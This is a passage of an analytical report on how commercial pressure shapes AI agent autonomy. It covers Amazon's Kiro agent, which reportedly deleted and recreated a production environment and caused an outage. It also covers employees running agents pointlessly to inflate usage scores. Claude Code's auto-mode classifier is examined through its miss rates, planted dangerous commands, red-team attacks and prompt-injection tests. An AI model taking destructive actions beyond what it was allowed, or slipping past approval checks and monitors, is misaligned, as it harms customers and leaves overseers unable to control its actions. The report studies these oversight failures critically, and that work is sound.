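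Timing may explain more of the gap with later surveys than any of the factors above. The questionnaire ran from July to October 2025, and agents, especially coding agents, now work for much longer without help. GitHub's 2026 rewrite of its Copilot runtime, in which agents worked alone inside their own branches, would have been an outlier in this sample.

### Questions about commercial pressure

Surveyors ask in detail why firms hold agents back, but few ask what leads firms to grant them autonomy. HFS's respondents cited concerns including regulatory exposure (35%), reputational damage (34%) and a lack of mature testing methods (32%). The security chiefs Kai surveyed cited a lack of trust in automated decisions (52%). Dynatrace presents such answers as "barriers to production", which implies that agents ought to be in production.

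A survey by Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security, comes closest to measuring how commercial pressure affects the approvals that agents need. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, reports that nearly three-quarters of the organisations surveyed let agents modify code, the pipelines that test and release code, or production systems. Only 37% enforce manual security reviews. When asked what hinders fixing security problems before deployment, 39% cited business pressure to release software quickly and 35% cited concerns about slowing development. Release pressure was the leading obstacle in every region except Latin America. These answers show that commercial pressure hinders the fixing of security flaws in software, which makes a similar effect on agent approvals plausible, but the survey did not measure that effect.

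Of Vanson Bourne's 3,600 survey respondents, 87% said that AI initiatives need faster authorisation to stay competitive. The high figure is unsurprising, since a manager who disagreed would have had to defend slow authorisation or dismiss the competition. And 91% said that their organisation's approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needs to be more effective. While 45% placed strong governance, access controls and responsible use among the highest priorities, 26% placed deploying AI as quickly as possible there. Managers appear to want approval to be both quicker and better, but the survey did not require them to choose between the two.

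Monte Carlo's survey found that 64% of respondents thought their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support, rising to 75% among software developers and engineers. Illumio similarly found that 62% agreed that they deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. These answers show that deployment was hasty, at least as staff remember it, but not why. A team can be unprepared because a rival launched first, or because nobody thought about support. Sekuj, writing for Monte Carlo, attributes the haste to competition and adds that the company is "not arguing for a slowdown".

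Sekuj also reports that, among builders who said they had deployed too fast, 63% had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they did not know about, and 70% expected to rebuild much of what they had shipped. The article gives no matching figures for builders who had not rushed, so it is unclear how much haste contributed to these problems. It gives the same two figures for builders at firms where only engineering is accountable for failures, which may be a coincidence or an error in the write-up.

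Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that defining what a new agent may do is hard, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Firms therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but in his experience they rarely do. This explanation does not depend on pressure from competitors. Illumio sells products that impose such restrictions, so he has an interest in the argument, but it fits the economics of oversight, which delays work immediately while the losses it might prevent are uncertain.

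Another survey found that many organisations had loosened oversight. AI News wrote that it was unclear whether they trusted the models more or were under pressure to deploy regardless. The published results discussed here do not show which explanation is right, because a firm that removes an approval step after a year of clean logs gives the same answer as one that removes it to meet a launch date.

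The surveys also record managers' beliefs about agents' permissions, which may differ from the actual permissions. In Monte Carlo's sample, half of the senior leaders had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they did not know about, although 82% said they had clear authority to intervene. No survey measured how many harmful actions human reviewers caught, so a firm whose staff approve every prompt without reading it would count as supervised in all of them.

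In a more useful survey, each firm would describe one approval step it had removed, giving the date of the change, who requested it, and the error rate on record at the time. An auditor could check the answers against the agent's permission settings and logs. Pan and colleagues are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as a follow-up to their study.

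## Amazon: usage targets, an outage and new review rules

Amazon's experience with its coding agent, Kiro, comes closer to such a record than any of the surveys, because journalists obtained internal documents and the company responded publicly. Amazon has a large stake in how people interpret the episode because it sells agents through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and pushes its own engineers to use them. GeekWire reported that AWS earned $12.5 billion in operating income in a single quarter and that much of the $200 billion Amazon planned to invest in 2026 was for AI infrastructure.

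### Kiro and the 80% target

AWS launched its agent Kiro in July 2025 and promoted it as a more disciplined successor to "vibe coding", in which people describe a program to an AI and largely accept what comes back. Kiro would work from written specifications instead. Employees told the Financial Times that by February 2026 Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. The newspaper did not report when Amazon had set the target.

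A weekly-use target measures how many developers use an agent, not how much autonomy they give it. A developer who asks Kiro to explain one error message counts the same as one who lets it change live systems all week, so developers can meet the target without removing any approval requirements. Wider use can still raise the risk. If the share of developers using an agent rose from 20% to 80%, an unnoticed fault in the access settings would have about four times as many chances to cause damage, even if no one had relaxed any rules.

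### An agent with its operator's permissions

AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in part of mainland China in mid-December 2025. Kiro's role became public two months later, when the Financial Times published an account from four people familiar with the matter, who said the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran. This can be a sensible way to repair a test copy, but on a production system it leaves customers without the service until the rebuild is finished.

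Employees said Amazon treated AI tools such as Kiro as an extension of the person running them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers made the changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees connected the earlier outage to Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant.

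All of these sources were anonymous. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of the December outage, but the newspaper's account does not quote its findings on the cause.

### Amazon's reply

In a rebuttal published on 20 February 2026, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. The misconfigured control was a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual action. The interruption was limited to one service in one of the company's 39 geographic regions and did not affect computing, storage, database or AI services. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company had also told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence"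 and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In its rebuttal, Amazon also said it had introduced "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for production access, and presented them as part of its normal practice of learning from incidents of any size. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. Kiro worked with its operator's permissions, so if a colleague reviews only the engineer's request for access, an agent could inherit that access and act without further review.

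Amazon described the interruption as brief but gave no duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

Amazon also did not explain what happened to Kiro's own approval prompt. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. An overly broad role explains why a deletion could succeed, but not why nobody refused it. Kiro may have asked for approval and the engineer accepted, which would mean the prompt failed as a check. Or someone may have set Kiro to proceed without asking, which would mean Amazon let an engineer switch off the prompt while working on a live system. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" fits the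 second explanation better, but the public record does not establish which is correct.

### User error and agent error

Amazon's distinction has some merit because it points to a fix that guards against more than AI errors. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. Narrowing the role would stop a tired engineer or a faulty script as well as an agent. If Amazon had blamed the language model and replaced it with a better one, the role would still have been too broad.

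Amazon claims that any tool could have caused the fault, but the risk depends on how likely each tool is to cause one. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but most would probably have hesitated, since they know which systems customers depend on and would have to answer for the outage. Giving an agent an engineer's access does not give it that knowledge or accountability. Amazon may be right that mistakes are no more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates for agents or people.

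The company also told the Financial Times that the cause was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The two are hard to separate, because a firm sets an agent's autonomy largely through access controls and approval settings. An agent whose role allows it to delete a live environment without anyone else's approval has the autonomy to do so, whether or not anyone intended that. Someone defined the role, someone decided that AI tools should have their operators' permissions, and an engineer then gave Kiro the task. "User error" describes only the last of these decisions, or perhaps the first.

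The label also matters commercially. GeekWire noted that Amazon sells these tools to AWS customers, which makes any story about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. If the user was at fault, customers have no reason to doubt the product. Yet the remedy limits what engineers can do alone in production, and therefore probably what their agents can do. A firm trying to prevent a repeat would do better to ask which control should have stopped the deletion and who decided it was unnecessary.

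### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site failed several times within weeks of the rebuttal. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders on 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and another 6.3 million in an outage on 5 March. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 22,000 users had complained to the tracking site Downdetector about an outage that month, which Amazon attributed to "a software code deployment".

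Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's technology, asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. The briefing note, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each failure spread widely. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics and said the contributing factors included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Fortune, citing CNBC, reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting.

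The note is the strongest evidence in this episode that people inside Amazon connected AI use with outages, because it is an internal document written before the company had a public position to defend. But it lists AI as one of several factors and, according to the Financial Times, did not specify which incidents the group would discuss.

Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop, according to CNBC's reporting as described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Canadian Occupational Safety describes this as a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers working on those systems had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level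 engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

Amazon rejected much of this in a second public rebuttal. It said only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to Amazon, none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. The company blamed its own systems for letting an engineering team's "user error" have a broader impact than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

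Amazon's denials are narrow, and much of the reporting could be accurate even if they are true. The rebuttal covers outages from a single week, while the trend in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg. "AI-written code" is also a smaller category than "AI-assisted changes". An engineer who changes a system on an AI tool's bad advice, which is roughly what Amazon says happened, has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. The reset as reported applied to all changes on the 335 systems, so AI-assisted changes there would have needed more approvals than before, even if Amazon had no approval rule specifically for AI.

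The accounts conflict more directly on senior sign-off. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety that it was inaccurate to suggest junior and mid-level engineers now needed senior approval for every AI-assisted change. Some changes could still require that approval, but Amazon's statement contradicts the Financial Times's description of Treadwell's note. Since neither side has published the note, the safest conclusion is that Amazon added checks to critical retail systems and that a general rule for AI-assisted work is unproven.

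The size of the losses helps explain why Amazon accepted slower releases. If each lost order cost it $2 in profit, the outage on 5 March cost about $12.6 million, enough to pay for 140,000 hours of review at the $90 an hour used earlier for approvals. The $2 is a guess, and many shoppers presumably came back later. But Amazon bore much of this loss itself, so it had a strong reason to pay for more review. This explains December's safeguards less well, because Amazon tightened production access after an interruption it considered trivial.

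### Staff who ran agents to raise their scores

In May 2026, two months after the retail outages, the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that some employees, under pressure to use AI, were running agents on unnecessary work to use more tokens. Employees create these agents on MeshClaw, an internal platform that Amazon had begun to deploy, and the agents connect to workplace software. They can start code deployments, sort emails and use messaging apps such as Slack.

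By then Amazon's target was for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week, and it had started to track token consumption on internal leaderboards. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one employee told the newspaper. Amazon told staff it would not use the statistics in performance evaluations, but several employees believed that managers were watching the numbers. The company had recently restricted access so that only an employee and their manager could see that employee's figures.

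Unlike the weekly target, a token count rewards autonomy. An agent uses few tokens while it waits for approval, but it can use them all night if it runs unattended. Employees who want a higher score therefore have a reason to remove approvals and give agents tasks that need no supervision. None of the reports describes an employee who dropped a safety check to raise their score. But some Amazon employees were worried about agents that could act on a user's behalf, and one said MeshClaw's "default security posture terrifies me".

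A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*. That is about 23 million tokens per worker per day, or very roughly 17 million words, while a person reading steadily for eight hours might get through 120,000. Much of the total is probably text that agents process again at each step, so the comparison overstates what a supervisor would need to read. Even so, people could have checked only a small part of what those agents did.

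Meta's leaderboard came down after the news site The Information reported on it. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, defended the spending behind it, saying that his best engineer used tokens worth as much as his salary and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. One exceptional engineer's results are weak evidence that the other 60 trillion tokens were useful, particularly once staff know their usage is being counted. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* mentions similar gaming at Microsoft. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that companies get the behaviour they reward. He added that most people will not try a new way of working without some incentive, which is a fair defence of having targets.

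Amazon closed Kirorank, a leaderboard that scored staff on their activity in Kiro. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates the closure to May. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Treadwell told employees that the ranking had "good intentions" but had created extra costs, and he asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, a spokesperson called the ranking a beta project that employees had built and Amazon had never formally approved. The spokesperson also said that Amazon does not require teams to use AI tools or treat individual usage as a performance metric, and that it monitors tokens to understand costs and efficiency.

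Treadwell reportedly objected to the computing bill. Pointless agent activity also creates security risk, because each extra agent holds its user's permissions while it runs, but the bill is much easier to measure.

### How far the pressure explains the outages

Amazon had strong pressure to adopt AI and weak access controls at about the same time. A numerical target, leaderboards and several employees' accounts are good evidence of the pressure. The evidence of weak controls is better, because Amazon itself described the role as misconfigured. No public evidence shows that the pressure caused the weak controls or any of the outages.

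The Cost Explorer role might have been too broad for years before Kiro existed. Even without a usage target, engineers may also have given AI tools the same permissions they had themselves, simply because setting up a narrower set takes work. No date for the target has been published, so it is unclear whether it was in force by mid-December, or for how long. Amazon introduced the token leaderboards in 2026, so they cannot explain the December outage.

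Job cuts are another possible explanation for the retail outages. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. If the engineers are right, commercial pressure still contributed by leaving fewer people to review changes and respond to faults. That would make human-written changes riskier too.

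Outside sources offer some support for the idea that developers supervise AI less closely when they are rushed. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster "end up giving the AI a bit too much latitude". He had heard this from clients and said he was not referring to AWS. TechTarget also cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. Only 48% always check AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% do not trust it to be functionally correct. The reported results do not include developers' reasons for skipping the check, though they may well be short of time.

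Amazon's postmortem could settle much of this for the December case if it showed when the role received its permissions, who approved them, whether Kiro's prompt was active, and why nobody sought a second approval. If the team had recently changed the permissions, the prompt settings or its approval practice to use Kiro more, that would be evidence of commercial pressure. The Stack observed that Amazon publishes only about one full postmortem a year.

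### Amazon's rules at the end of 2026

Amazon returned to the subject of usage metrics in October 2026. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) contains a memo to the company's software engineers and a revised description of their job. The memo describes measures such as token use and lines of code as "deeply flawed" and warns against turning them into targets. It also states that these measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter", but the published memo contains no data to support this. Any such correlation would be hard to interpret, because good teams may adopt new tools sooner and some staff had been inflating their figures.

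The memo gives engineers more room to decline AI. If current tools do not help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and they should document why. But managers should look into the 10% of teams that use AI least, and check whether the heaviest users deliver more. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) notes that the memo does not settle whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions. The memo does say it is appropriate for engineers to use the figures, "with care and judgement", when thinking about their careers. That is hard to reconcile with the assurances given in May, and an engineer who wants a promotion would probably still keep the numbers up.

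| Rule or practice | Latest public position |
|---|---|
| Peer review for production access | Mandatory since the December 2025 incident; Amazon has not defined "peer" or specified whether the rule covers agents |
| Extra approvals on about 335 retail systems | A 90-day measure from March 2026, so due to end around June; unclear which checks became permanent |
| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Reported by the Financial Times; Amazon denies a rule for every such change |
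| More than 80% of developers using AI each week | Tilo still described the target as current in October 2026 |
| Kirorank | Closed |
| Token and adoption figures | Visible to employees and their managers as of May 2026; accepted in October as one guide to performance |

Amazon's longer-term answer seems to be automated control. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, June 2026) reports a senior Amazon security engineer's view that human approval breaks down under repetition because people are inconsistent. This is hard to reconcile with the company's decision to require more peer review after the Kiro incident, unless Amazon keeps such review for rare and serious changes. AWS now sells Greenlight, which blocks agents' actions that violate a company's policies, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). It uses automated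 reasoning, a way of checking rules mathematically. A policy enforced this way could have stopped the reported deletion of the Cost Explorer environment, if someone had thought to write it and Kiro's operator could not switch it off.

Amazon still advertises speed and autonomy. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team that took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Goldberg, an Amazon engineer, wrote in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (2026) that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of a new product. The product is an emulator that customers download and run locally, so the agents could write it without changing a live AWS service. Moore (2026) reported in *'Get the foundation right'* that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, urged companies in late November to be bold in deploying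 AI.

Amazon has set a target for how many developers should use AI each week, but it has not published a limit on how often an agent may cause harm before it loses access to production, or a figure for how many dangerous changes its peer reviewers catch.

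## Claude Code: from approving every action to automatic approval

Amazon has not disclosed whether Kiro asked for approval before it deleted the Cost Explorer environment, or whether anyone would have read the request. Anthropic has published much more about how people respond to such requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, including how many dangerous commands they stop. In 2026, it used these figures to justify changing the product's default setting. In February, Claude Code asked the user to approve most actions by default. By late September, the default in ordinary sessions on every plan was for a second AI model to decide whether to allow them. Anthropic earns money from the agent's use, and it produced or paid for most of the evidence behind the change.

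### Four ways to handle permissions

Claude Code edits files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and accesses the network from a developer's computer. Its permission settings determine which actions need a person's approval.

| Setting | What happens before an action runs | Main cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A person accepts or refuses it | Constant interruptions | As good as the person's attention |
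| Isolate the agent | Nothing, but the agent can reach only what is inside a closed-off area (a sandbox) | Setting up each new tool; work that needs the network breaks the isolation | Limits the damage even when nobody notices an error |
| Skip permissions | Almost nothing | None at the time | Almost none |
| Let a second model decide | A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, allows or blocks it | Extra tokens and a short delay | Depends on how many dangerous actions the classifier misses |

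Anthropic calls the last of these auto mode. Its user documentation, *Permission modes*, describes settings in between. One accepts file edits automatically but still requires approval for most commands, while plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a written plan. Developers can also use auto mode inside a sandbox.

On the ladder of autonomy, Claude Code is at "act after approval" when the user approves each action. Auto mode is closest to "act alone within limits", except that a classifier model interprets the limits separately for each action. It can therefore treat two similar commands differently, unlike a fixed limit such as a $100 cap on refunds, which applies the same way every time.

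### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this largely to approval fatigue.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer will also approve 97% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Auto mode approves an even higher share of harmless actions, 99.6%. Whether prompts protect anyone depends on how many dangerous actions reviewers stop, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

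Anthropic ran this test on 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That 5% is lower than the 10% caught by the tired reviewer in the earlier approval-cost calculation.

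The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers on a live system might do better. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful or more trusting of the set-up. But the decline within sessions is still good evidence that more prompts lead to less attention, because all the prompts appeared in the same artificial setting.

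The content of the prompts is part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. Users may be unable to judge a command's effect from its text, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which are easier to assess, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been turned down over the design of the work rather than its safety, but the rejections show that users read the plans.

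Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not know of one. This gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

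The same survey suggests that autonomy depends more on the developer than on the task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1%. A company that set autonomy according to risk would want the activity to matter much more. The data are self-reported and come from the 203 of 583 submissions left after the researchers removed duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses. The sample is not representative of developers in general.

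Many Claude Code users had stopped approving actions one at a time before Anthropic changed the default. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and 48% had one that allowed all or nearly all commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Each user could save time immediately by removing a prompt, so no manager or vendor had to order this.

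### The February 2026 usage study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people loosen their supervision as they gain experience. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the service other companies use to build agents on Claude. For privacy reasons they could not read the sessions themselves, so they took measures such as running time from the product's records and had Claude make judgements such as how complex a task was.

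| Measure | Starting point | Later point |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9%, among more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, around the start of October 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |

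A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The longest turns are the top one in a thousand by duration. The median turn length stayed close to 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

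The experienced users in the approval figures were unusually heavy users. The data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users might have wanted automatic approval from the start, so some of the rise from 20% to 40% may reflect how they differ from occasional users rather than a change that came with experience. Following the same people over time would separate the two explanations.

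Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check actions beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but most interruptions seem to concern the quality of the work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

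Interruption also comes too late for some errors. A user who notices after ten minutes that an agent is building the wrong feature has lost ten minutes, but a deletion can finish before anyone reads the command. The increase from 5% to 9% is good evidence that experienced users keep steering their agents, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a dangerous action.

### Whether models can handle more autonomy than users grant

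Anthropic concluded from three main pieces of evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it called a "deployment overhang". First, the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that existing models had unused ability. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Third, the research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed 50% of the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

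The METR comparison does not establish a gap, because five hours is the time a person would need and 42 minutes is the time the agent ran. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute run covers about five hours of human work. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. A 50% success rate also means that half of the attempts fail, which would be a good reason to keep checking. The short median turn does not show reluctance either, since renaming a variable may take 45 seconds however much the user trusts the agent.

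The fall to 3.3 in the staff figures could also mean that users adjusted to a better model. If Claude improved between August and December, they would have needed to intervene less. There would be an overhang only if they had adjusted too little. The steady growth in the longest turns is more suggestive of an overhang, but as Anthropic acknowledges, it could also come from people attempting larger tasks or from product improvements.

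An experiment would be a better test. Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to more or less autonomy on similar tasks, then compare how much work they had to undo and how much serious harm occurred. If the group with more autonomy did no worse, the claim would hold for those tasks. However, the experiment would have to be very large to tell us much about rare disasters. If serious errors occurred in one of every 10,000 sessions on average, there would be about a 37% chance that a trial of 10,000 sessions included none.

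Anthropic would gain if people believed the claim, because longer runs use more tokens and customers who feel they are under-using a product may expand their use of it. Anthropic reports that users already spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code. Other sellers have the same interest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more than people ask of them.

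The study also advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The advice helps a company that sells long unattended runs, but it is probably right about approval prompts, given how few dangerous commands the testers later caught. Firms still need a different check, because weak prompts are not evidence that models need less checking.

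### Auto mode's error rates

In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, actions that only read information generally run straight away, and a classifier reviews riskier ones such as shell commands. A fast filter that errs towards blocking checks every action the classifier receives, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the actions the filter flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

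Anthropic's March article reported auto mode's results on three sets of actions. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done something dangerous that the user had not authorised. Anthropic called this 17% "the honest number", and it deserves some credit for its candour, since it could have led with the 5.7%.

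Fifty-two is a small sample. The 17% corresponds to 9 misses, and a range of true miss rates could easily produce that result. The usual 95% range contains every rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|9/52 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52)

Solving this for *p* gives a range of about 9% to 30% for the share of overreaching actions that auto mode misses. The calculation treats the 52 cases as a random sample, but Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. If unnoticed cases are harder for a classifier to recognise, the true rate could be higher than 17%.

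With the two-stage design, Anthropic also accepted less safety in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to a twentieth of that rate but raised misses to 17%.

The stricter version might be worth its cost for some firms. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that one action in 10,000 is harmful and each interruption costs $0.50. In every 10,000 actions, the stricter filter would wrongly block 810 more, at a cost of $405, and catch an average of about 0.1 more harmful actions. It would therefore pay for itself if a harmful action cost more than about $3,900, which is less than the value of a database that customers depend on but more than that of a scratch file.

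Anthropic has a reasonable defence. If 8.5% of actions were blocked, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions and start asking the user again. At 0.4%, that would take 5,000 actions. Users who find a check annoying may switch it off and have no protection. But this defence still rests on what users will tolerate, and commercial pressure has the same effect on the design whether it comes from the vendor or from impatient customers.

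### No checks, habitual clicking or careful review

Anthropic said in March that auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, is a substantial improvement for someone who skips permission checks but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The table shows how many of 1,000 dangerous actions would get through under different arrangements. The comparison is rough because the tests used different actions.

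| Check | Dangerous actions let through, per 1,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | By definition |
| Person who has already seen 50 or more prompts | About 950 | Anthropic's paid testers |
| Average person approving prompts | 864 | The same test |
| Auto mode, real overreach | About 170 (range 90 to 300) | 52 cases at Anthropic |
| Auto mode, planted commands | 110 | The commands shown to the paid testers |
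| Careful reviewer | 50 | Assumes that the reviewer catches 95% |

Auto mode did far better than the testers on the planted commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so keeping an average reviewer alongside it would have stopped just six more. The commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, so they may have been easier for a classifier to catch than the mistakes of an agent that is trying to help.

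More autonomy can offset some of the safety gain. A person approving prompts missed about eight times as many planted commands as auto mode did. If a firm responds to auto mode by running eight times as many actions, with the same share of them dangerous, it will suffer about as much harm as before. Such an increase is plausible for a team that starts leaving agents to work overnight, which Anthropic advertises as a benefit.

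Nobody has published a comparable figure for careful developers protecting their own production systems, though that figure would matter most to a firm with good habits. The assumed 95% may be too high. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to high-stakes production infrastructure themselves.

### Later tests

The first independent evaluation found much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% range 73.8% to 87.4%), and its classifier wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed. The researchers describe this as a stress test and say it does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from a different mix of work. The result does show that no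 single miss rate can describe auto mode, because the rate depends heavily on how clearly people write their requests.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since that test in April. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran artificial attacks against it, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen it. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept one set of attacks hidden from Anthropic, which is a good safeguard against tuning the classifier to the test. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed.

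Trajectory Labs, another outside company that Anthropic paid, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. With permission checks off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was still only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models and 720 attempts on each. Because the models themselves resisted almost every attack, the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode added.

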